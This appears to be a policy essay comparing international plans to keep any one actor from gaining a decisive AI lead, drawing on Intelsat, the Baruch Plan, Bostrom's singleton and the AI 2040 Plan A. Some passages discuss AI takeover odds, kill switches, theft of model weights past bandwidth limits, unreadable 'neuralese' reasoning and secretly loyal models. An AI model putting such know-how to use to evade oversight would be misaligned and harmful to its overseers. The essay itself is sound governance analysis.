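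The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. The allies accepted this arrangement partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%.

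Forethought likes the model because the technology, like AI, was commercial and strategically important, and because the United States chose to share control even though it could have built the network alone. The founders also agreed quickly, within two years of the American law that started the project. A small group negotiated first and left the hardest questions for later.

MacAskill's version would have nine founders: the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying shares, but companies would get no vote. Members would need permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, and would have to let inspectors check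 that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more existing labs to develop AGI, and eventually superintelligence.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the eight other founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained models above the limit without permission nor attacked members. The last 23% would be for sale in stages. Voting power would match ownership. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones, such as choosing the lab, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds.

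Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model. If all the shares carry votes, its 52% is 14.7 percentage points short of the two-thirds it needs. With the support of all eight other founders it has 67%, which is just enough, but if one medium-sized founder objects, it has to find votes elsewhere. It can veto any decision, since everyone else together has only 48%, and it can decide ordinary questions, such as the project's budget, on its own.

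But not all the shares would carry votes. Companies get none, nobody can vote with shares that the project hasn't sold yet, and MacAskill doesn't make clear whether countries could vote with the 10% that comes with good standing. If the project counts only the shares that carry votes, the American position becomes much stronger:

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
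|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | Yes |

At the start, then, the two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States at all. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, however the project counted the shares. The draft treaty omits this requirement, and any real treaty would need it.

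The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of those countries. These measures might work better than votes, which a government can ignore. But the US government could seize the data centres on its own soil and try to disable the switches. Dividing the weights also protects a stored model better than one in daily use, because the weights have to be put together and decrypted somewhere for the model to run.

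The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from an international project. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies would also have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He expects these arguments to succeed mainly if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is near, which he thinks is less likely than not. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power, and isn't sure it would be better than well-regulated private companies.

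### A slower project with open membership

An earlier plan would put safety ahead of speed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one laboratory, in a neutral country such as Singapore, the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead it together. Members would make cloud companies block all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This is the same limit as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out.

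The consortium would begin by trying to build a provably safe model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded, and otherwise it would stop and wait for new ideas. MacAskill's project would instead start by funding training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. The consortium would therefore be less likely to create a decisive lead by accident. But the consortium proposal doesn't address the difficult questions of whether governments would agree to it and what rules would enforce it.

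### Would a public monopoly be enough?

A single project could work well inside the member countries, because governments can inspect companies on their own soil, cut off their chips and prosecute them. The founding countries of Intelsat for AGI would also control much of the chip supply chain, but not the part run by Taiwan's TSMC, which nobody can currently replace. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

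His limit of 10^27 FLOP is too high to create a monopoly straight away. It is about ten times the size of today's largest runs, so labs could keep training models like their current ones without permission and use them to improve their methods. As with any compute limit, labs could train more capable models within it each year as methods improve. The project could lower the limit, but the draft treaty does not restrict algorithmic research or how labs use their existing models. Hausenloy and colleagues' lower limit leaves a larger margin, and they too expected the consortium would have to keep reducing it.

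A military exception would create another loophole. Intelsat's members kept their own classified satellites outside the shared network without harming its purpose. But a member that kept a classified AI project outside Intelsat for AGI could use it to gain the decisive lead that the treaty was meant to prevent.

The national version is meant to give its controller a decisive lead, so it fails the condition that the controller must not gain one. MacAskill's version does better if the founders' veto and the kill switches work. The United States would still decide ordinary questions alone, and the draft's list of major decisions omits starting a training run and setting how much computing power goes to automated AI research. A general safety policy for development, which needs two-thirds of the votes, might cover these decisions, but a treaty should list them because they determine how fast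 an intelligence explosion goes.

Like Intelsat, the project would start under interim rules, and the members would agree on permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. America's allies in Intelsat could count on getting better terms later because everyone expected America's technological advantage to shrink. With AI, that advantage might grow, and a country with superintelligence would have little reason to give up votes. At that point the project might even function as a world government, a possibility Forethought's researchers have discussed.

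China is the biggest problem for all of these plans. Intelsat had no need to stop the Soviet Union from launching its own network, which it did in 1971, because a rival telephone system was not dangerous in the way a rival superintelligence would be. MacAskill would let China buy shares but not be a founder, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Even if China bought every share on sale, its 23% would not be enough to block a major decision. It would also give up its own frontier training and help pay for a superintelligence controlled mainly by the United States.

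China could also stay out and comply. It would then get paid access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. Half of the 10% for compliant countries is divided equally and half by population, so China, with a little under a fifth of the world's people, would own about 1% of the project if everyone else complied too. That is a poor return for giving up the chance to build superintelligence, and the promise about sovereignty would be worth little to China if nobody could make the United States keep it.

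If China did neither, the members would cut it off from trade in AI. This would hurt China but probably wouldn't stop it, because it makes its own AI chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He also pointed out that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

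MacAskill says that compliance must be verifiable but doesn't explain how to verify it, and he leaves enforcement to a vote of the members. In practice, the project would protect itself against a Chinese breach by being far ahead. Because the other founders are nearly all American allies, Chinese leaders would face the same choice as with a purely American project, and could reasonably decide to attack the data centres before the project finished its work. Only a plan that gave China real control, as the consortium might, would remove the motive to attack, and the United States would have to agree to share its most powerful technology with its main rival.

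## The case for a world authority over AI research and hardware

The draft treaty relies on the United States and China to inspect each other, and MacAskill's project relies on the United States to let its allies restrain it. In both plans the strongest governments help to police themselves, so they could exempt their own laboratories, and the rules would not bind governments that stayed outside. The argument for a world authority is that only a body above states could apply the same rules to an American military laboratory, a Chinese company and a small group of academics.

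To do so, it would need five powers that no international body now has over AI:

- It would own the largest clusters of AI chips, or license their owners, so that nobody could start a frontier training run without its consent.
- It would control how many advanced chips the world makes and who gets them.
- It would license research that could make AI more capable, including tangential research that would help people get around the chip rules.
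- Its inspectors could enter any site they suspected, whether or not the host government agreed.
- It could punish or stop a violator without any government having a veto.

Most proposals for an international AI agency are much weaker. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* suggests that the G7 countries back an institution to design standards for managing compute. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty body under the United Nations. Standards and treaties bind only the governments that accept them, so neither plan would cover a leading lab whose government refused to join.

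The US government once proposed a body with nearly all of these powers over atomic energy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the proposal as a precedent for an international partnership that would hold advanced AI.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up a commission to find ways of controlling atomic energy. The US State Department needed a plan to present to it, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to write one: Tennessee Valley Authority chairman David Lilienthal, physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They worked almost full time for seven weeks to produce *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

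The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously decided that it couldn't work on its own if countries promised not to build bombs while keeping their own atomic industries. The main problem was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. A reactor that produces plutonium for power stations can also produce it for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge how the owner meant to use it.

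Inspection would also be an enormous job. A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to monitor meters and people, probably including science students. Few able people would want a career of looking for signs of bad faith. Those who took it would fall behind the technology, and they could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

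Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else, some of it under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at anyone's intentions, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing" uranium would be illegal, and any uranium mine the authority didn't run would be a clear warning.

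Allowing only the authority to own large clusters would also help with forbidden research on permitted old models. Inspectors under the draft AI treaty could not easily detect this research, but with this rule they would only have to find the cluster.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into bomb fuel and building the weapon. They considered medical tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors safe. These power reactors would use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could use in a bomb without a difficult separation process. They estimated that a country that diverted one reactor's fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

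The consultants had expected to leave about half of all atomic power in national hands because they thought this kind of denaturing would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations written for its lessons about AI, point out that it is not technically possible. An AI authority could make a similar mistake about which models are harmless, and it would have much less experience to go on than physicists had with uranium.

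The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, which was one reason they wanted the authority to do the dangerous research itself. An agency that only policed others would soon know less than the people it policed, and the authority had to be the first to know of any new route to a bomb. Research would also attract better staff, and engineers who visited a power plant to give advice would notice more than a hostile inspector.

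Two other details are relevant to AI. The consultants suggested that if the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the host country to let inspectors in. They said this approach needed more work, and it is much weaker than a right to inspect without consent. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world. If the system collapsed and each government seized whatever was on its soil, no country would gain a large lead.

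### How the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority and its monopoly on explosives research but added penalties. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. In his speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country should be able to veto it.

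Baruch's reason was that there would be little time to respond to a violation. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The UN Security Council could not punish anyone unless all five permanent members agreed, and one of them might be the violator.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe other changes that made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Punishment might include an atomic attack. Private companies, rather than the authority, would mine and refine uranium. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had disclosed much in return or given up their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the process, having given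 up little.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have had to disarm first and trust the others to obey the ban.

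In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither side was negotiating seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the Americans had given up hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviets wanted both propaganda and information about the American programme. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Both countries kept working on bombs during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and the world's stock of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

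The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That may be right, but one failure is weak evidence for it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing lessons mainly from the outcome, because a single large shock could have changed it. They also find the episode hopeful, because a plan that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of the first bomb.

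The wartime allies were turning into enemies, so the plan might have failed whatever it contained. But the order of the steps made things worse, because each government asked the other to give up its main protection first.

### From uranium to chips

Barnard and colleagues believed atomic energy could be controlled because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and rich deposits of uranium are rare. They said control would have been vastly more difficult if people could have got atomic energy from clay or iron.

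A world authority could control advanced chips much as it could control uranium, because few companies can make them. Ideas for better training methods would be harder to control because, as Scher's figures suggest, researchers can develop many of them on a handful of chips. The 1946 plan allowed open research on everything except explosives, on the grounds that attempts to suppress inquiry were doomed and led to inquisitions. A world authority over AI would have to license much more of its field than the atomic authority would have.

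An AI authority would also start from a worse position than a nuclear one would have in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and people already use it throughout the economy. In 1946 an international body could have taken over a few American plants whose commercial value was still unclear, but an AI authority would have to take over or license data centres that millions of businesses already depend on.

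Another of their comparisons, between AI and nuclear weapons, matters more for a decisive lead. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security, so the Soviet Union could accept being second. Nobody has found a similar point for AI, after which further progress adds little, and a country that comes second might stay behind for good. This strengthens the case for an authority, but it also gives the leading country more reason to refuse one.

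Seizing an AI data centre would also be more dangerous than seizing a nuclear plant. Baruch feared that a country could use a seized plant to make a bomb within 12 months. A country that seized a working data centre with the model weights inside could start using the model the same day. Spreading the data centres between countries would still help, since each government could seize only a fraction of the chips, but every country that held a copy of the best model could run it.

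The 1946 plan's proposal that the authority do the dangerous research itself is the hardest part to apply to AI. An agency that studied atomic explosives would have learned how to make better bombs without having to build an arsenal, but an agency that did frontier AI research would have the frontier models. It might then gain the decisive lead it was set up to prevent. If it left the research to the labs, however, it would fall behind them and miss new dangers.

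### The singleton and the vulnerable world

An authority with that much power might become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body above all others. To qualify, it would have to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a set of rules that effectively provided for their own enforcement.

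An agency would probably be a singleton if it had superintelligence and could stop any government from building it. An agency that only counted chips would not be one, because governments could still overrule it or fight each other about other things.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a general argument for creating some of these powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from simple materials, much like the atomic energy from clay that the 1946 consultants were glad to rule out.

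The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would use a destructive technology even if doing so would greatly harm them.

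Bostrom considers slowing down dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be enough in general. The two remedies he takes most seriously are preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would stop states. In the most extreme version of policing he describes, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings, and officers would step in if they saw someone making a weapon. He recognises that such a system could support tyranny. He also treats the hypothesis as a serious possibility rather than an established fact.

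Both remedies apply to a decisive lead in AI. Global governance would restrain governments and the labs they protect, and policing would catch a covert project run by a few people. How intrusive the policing has to be depends on how much hardware superintelligence needs. If it needs a huge data centre, the authority can monitor chips instead of people.

That might not last. One H100 running at its rated speed performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in a year, roughly 1/1,600 of what one of today's largest training runs requires. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, then after about seven years a single chip could match such a run in a year. Today's largest runs have not produced superintelligence, and strict rules would slow progress in efficiency. But an authority that failed to control research might eventually have to choose between monitoring individual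 researchers and letting small groups escape oversight.

### A world government by default

A world government could emerge without anyone voting for it. In Forethought's note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe how the first project to build AGI could become one. The builders have to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board itself would decide whether to hand power back.

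MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative. They claim only that the possibility makes some designs for a project more attractive. One such design gives control to several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. In their simplified model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. The risk would be 20% if one leader could do this alone, but 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, if four leaders had to act together.

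This calculation assumes that the leaders go bad independently. A war or a wave of authoritarian politics could affect all four at once, and a 5% chance of such an event would keep the risk near 5% however many countries joined. The risk also depends on how many leaders a takeover would require. If the US government could seize enough of the project's data centres to run the model alone, one leader would be enough, and the risk would return to 20%.

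They also want the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, as Intelsat's was, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. They would fix each country's share of the votes in advance. Under one person, one vote, a country might be able to take over after AGI by multiplying its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Equal votes for each country would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Fixed and weighted votes avoid both problems, though the weights could end up far from proportional to population.

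MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a body in which every country has a vote, partly because the United States would probably refuse to share power with everyone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Elsewhere, Forethought describes a coalition as more feasible than a UN-led project and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, but less legitimate and less likely to include China.

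A coalition like this could end up ruling countries that had no say in creating it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this prospect might drive outsiders to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project. The two propose offering outsiders a large share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but, as with Intelsat for AGI, nobody could make the coalition keep these promises. A world authority that governments set up beforehand, with China as a full member, would at least give all the main powers a say while they still had bargaining power.

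### An authority that states could switch off

A recent proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources is meant to provide the benefits of a world authority while keeping its power in check. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure sites, beginning with existing data centres. It would track chips from the factory to these sites, and nobody could do AI research elsewhere using more than a certain amount of compute. The organisation would lower this limit as methods improved. Governments would get access to its models for approved uses, and it would monitor how they used them.

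At first the organisation could act quickly, like the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which took over the regulation of those industries in six countries after the Second World War. But it could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences. Later, governments would regain control of more of the chips, with quotas that took account of population and need.

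Unlike the Baruch Plan, this plan would let member states keep the power to stop dangerous work themselves. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to models and then to chips. A large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could remotely shut down any computing site, including the organisation's own. As a last resort, a single country could destroy a site with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities.

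A low voting threshold for shutting down AI makes sense if the main danger is that somebody gets too far ahead. With 50 members and equal votes, 15 countries could halt a project that the other 35 were protecting. They could also threaten to halt everyone's AI unless they got concessions on trade or territory, and this threat would grow as economies came to depend on AI. The threshold would have to be high enough to prevent routine blackmail but low enough that the organisation's leaders could not buy off the opposition.

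A country with the hardware on its soil would have time to look for ways to disable the switches, and a determined government might succeed. The other members would then have only their missiles, and they would have to decide within days whether to fire them at a nuclear power. Having switches is still better than having none, because a government that tampered with one would reveal its intentions early.

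### Sovereignty and the veto

The most familiar objection to a world authority is that governments will not give up so much sovereignty. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. The objection is strongest against the power to enter any site, which would let foreigners into military laboratories. The authority could reduce resistance by controlling only the largest clusters and the most dangerous research, as the 1946 consultants tried to do with atomic energy. But an exception for military work would leave room for covert projects, as it would in the draft treaty.

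Abolishing the veto would achieve less than Baruch hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the veto was probably strategically worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which countries could make without a Security Council vote. An AI authority would face the same problem. It could find the United States or China guilty by 190 votes to 1 and still be unable to close a data centre in either country.

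Control of chip production would give the authority a way to respond to violations without using force. A country that seized a data centre would keep those chips but get no more, and it would fall behind as the authority's stock grew. This would work well against slow cheating but do little against a government that already had enough chips for an intelligence explosion. It also assumes that the authority controls the factories. If the best factories were in the territory of the country that broke the rules, the authority would lose them along with the data centre.

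A world authority would therefore formally cover more actors than a treaty or a coalition project, but it could control the two or three strongest states only with their consent. Small countries, companies and private groups could not resist a body backed by the United States and China. But if those two governments agreed that firmly, they could also enforce a treaty between them without creating a new sovereign.

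### Setting it up in time

International bodies with real power usually take years to create. The European Coal and Steel Community was unusually quick, but still took a little over two years from the first announcement in May 1950 until its institutions began work. It had only six members, and none of them was giving up a chance to dominate the others. Barnard and colleagues expected their atomic authority to take years to become fully operational. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, it would fall to a ninth during two years of negotiation, and the limits governments had in mind at the start would be badly out of date by the end.

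The transition would also remove the leader's advantage. In 1946 Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that any plan of control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, though the monopoly was going to end anyway. A government might accept this if it expects its lead in AI to fade, but one that expects to win within two years has a strong reason to prolong negotiations until it has won.

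The authority would also need some of its powers in order to be set up. It would have to know where the world's chips were to control them, but governments would be reluctant to reveal this to a body that could not yet protect them. It could not force an unwilling great power to join, and any coalition strong enough to do so would already be close to having a decisive lead.

Governments could avoid Baruch's mistake by making the first steps equal. The United States and China could declare their large data centres on the same day, admit inspectors at the same rate, and put matching amounts of compute under joint control at each stage. If either country quit after learning the other's secrets, it would already have made the same concessions. The United States would still give up more in total if it had more chips, so it would need a reason beyond the bargain itself to want the authority, such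 as fear of losing control of its own AI.

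## The case for keeping rivals level

Another way to prevent a decisive lead is to let many labs build frontier AI and keep their capabilities similar. A ban, a single project or a world authority would each stop most labs from building it. If dozens of companies in several countries have AI of about the same quality, none of them can easily dominate the rest, and nobody has to trust one controller with all of it.

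Governments could stop one AI lab from gaining a decisive lead by slowing AI progress and helping other labs catch up. A six-month lead matters less when AI is advancing slowly, and sharing research would shorten the lead.

### A ceiling that two countries raise together

The most detailed plan for doing both is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year story about how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, became known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence leads to extinction or a permanent concentration of power. It calls its new proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

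In the scenario, the United States offers China a deal in 2029, when American labs are about a year from automating their own programming. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the deal in three steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, and they find all but about 1.5% of existing chips, by the plan's estimate. Then they move all these chips into data centres that both countries can audit.

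*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes a first year in which nobody may train a new model. Companies can keep running the models they have, and each country fits the other's data centres with devices that check for forbidden training. Most other countries join by the end of the year, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

Training then resumes under a ceiling on how capable AI may be. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models. The American and Chinese governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the Consortium holds the ceiling at AI about as good as the best human experts. It spends several years using this AI to work out how to align a superintelligence before letting anyone build one.

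Keeping AI level would not be enough if one economy grew much faster than the other. In Alexander's example, an American economy growing 150% a year would grow about nine times as much over ten years as a Chinese one growing 100% a year. The plan therefore also limits AI-driven growth, which would take place in special zones that all parties monitor.

Alexander thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, doubts that Chinese leaders see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that the side that is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. But both sides have to want a deal at the same time, so the leader would need some other motive, such as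 fear of losing control of its own AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own labs first and then invite China to match it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he reasons that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. This is compatible with Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, because copying the leader is easier than overtaking it. However, six months would leave little time to negotiate the rest of the deal.

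### Total research transparency

To raise the ceiling together, the two governments would need to know what each other's labs were doing. Plan A would also make that information public. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, calls this total research transparency. Labs would immediately publish nearly all their code, experiments and training methods. Model weights, some training data and most conversations with customers would stay secret.

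The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, who can send any request but receive only the model's answers. All training and experiments take place in research data centres, where several companies work on the same campus and American and Chinese auditors log what they do. Weights go into a database that no human can read. Code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning go into a second database, and anyone can request material from it. Whatever leaves the campus also enters a public record. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

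An AI that does AI research would have to run on one of these campuses. This rule would close a gap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, where a lab could quietly use its old models to develop better methods. A lab might still disguise research as ordinary customer work, so the Consortium would also try to make the models it releases to the public bad at AI research.

To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a campus to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief could send out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in about 12 days. Stealing a model over the network would take decades, as Alexander says, only if the model were hundreds of times larger. The public record may be the better protection, because a thief would have to disguise the weights and buy up the bandwidth without anyone noticing.

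Publication is meant to remove the reward for racing. If one lab invents a better method, its competitors can read about it at once. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that humans can't read. Each lab now has a reason to explore it in case a rival does first, even though many researchers think it would make AI less safe. Under total transparency, labs could see that nobody else was working on it, and a lab that tried it would gain little. Outsiders could also check whether a company or government had trained a model to be secretly loyal to it.

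The leader would keep some of its advantage, since even a published idea gives its originator the head start Bostrom described. Other advantages, such as very large collections of training data, are hard to copy.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, wrote *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) after months of seeking information from AI companies for a public report on the risk of losing control of AI. According to Cotra, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but it could not ask for a detailed description of the company's training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months only a few people at METR could discuss everything it had learned.

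Cotra thinks total transparency would make it far easier to work out what the rules should be and to enforce them. Scientists could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and competitors, who have the most relevant expertise, could point out a breach as it happened. But she calls it "a very tall order". The government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside audits.

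The plan acknowledges that publication would help covert projects. Its very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and auditors released only redacted reports, 47% would still leak, mostly through what people remember when they go home. Stopping researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside might cut the figure to 14%, but governments would then have to trust the auditors confined with them. The plan favors publication on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than covert projects. By its figures, publication would leak only 20 percentage points more than the security barrier with redacted reports, which is the more practical form of secrecy, so publication seems a reasonable choice as long as covert projects have few chips.

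### Data centres as hostages

If one country abandoned the deal, it could use all the chips it had built while the deal was in force to race ahead. To prevent this, Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received encrypted messages from China, and vice versa. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy or seize the other's new data centres, returning both to roughly the compute they had before the deal. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

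Putting the data centres in remote places outside both countries should let an attacker destroy them without killing many people. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own. He also argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines and hidden missiles can survive a first strike, so a government has time to think. A government that expected to lose its data centres might rush to use them first, or try to seize them, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction.

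### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" in their launch post for *AI 2040* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours, they put the probability that something like it will happen at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

Another author, Eli Lifland, compared Plan A with the alternatives. Hamamoto reports his estimates, along with the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave for each plan actually happening:

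| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize power | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Regulate American labs only | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| The leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
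| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than the other four. He estimates a 28% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, nearly twice Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe, and only a 42% chance of a great future. People who think AI is less likely to seize power would see a smaller benefit from the deal and might not think it worth the upheaval.

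### Deterrence without a deal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in March 2025 that the major powers were already approaching a standoff in which each could threaten the others' data centres. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This deterrence doesn't require a treaty, because no state should bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

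The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first use spies to find out what its rival was building. Then it might have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, then bomb the building. The last step would be to threaten a wider war. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

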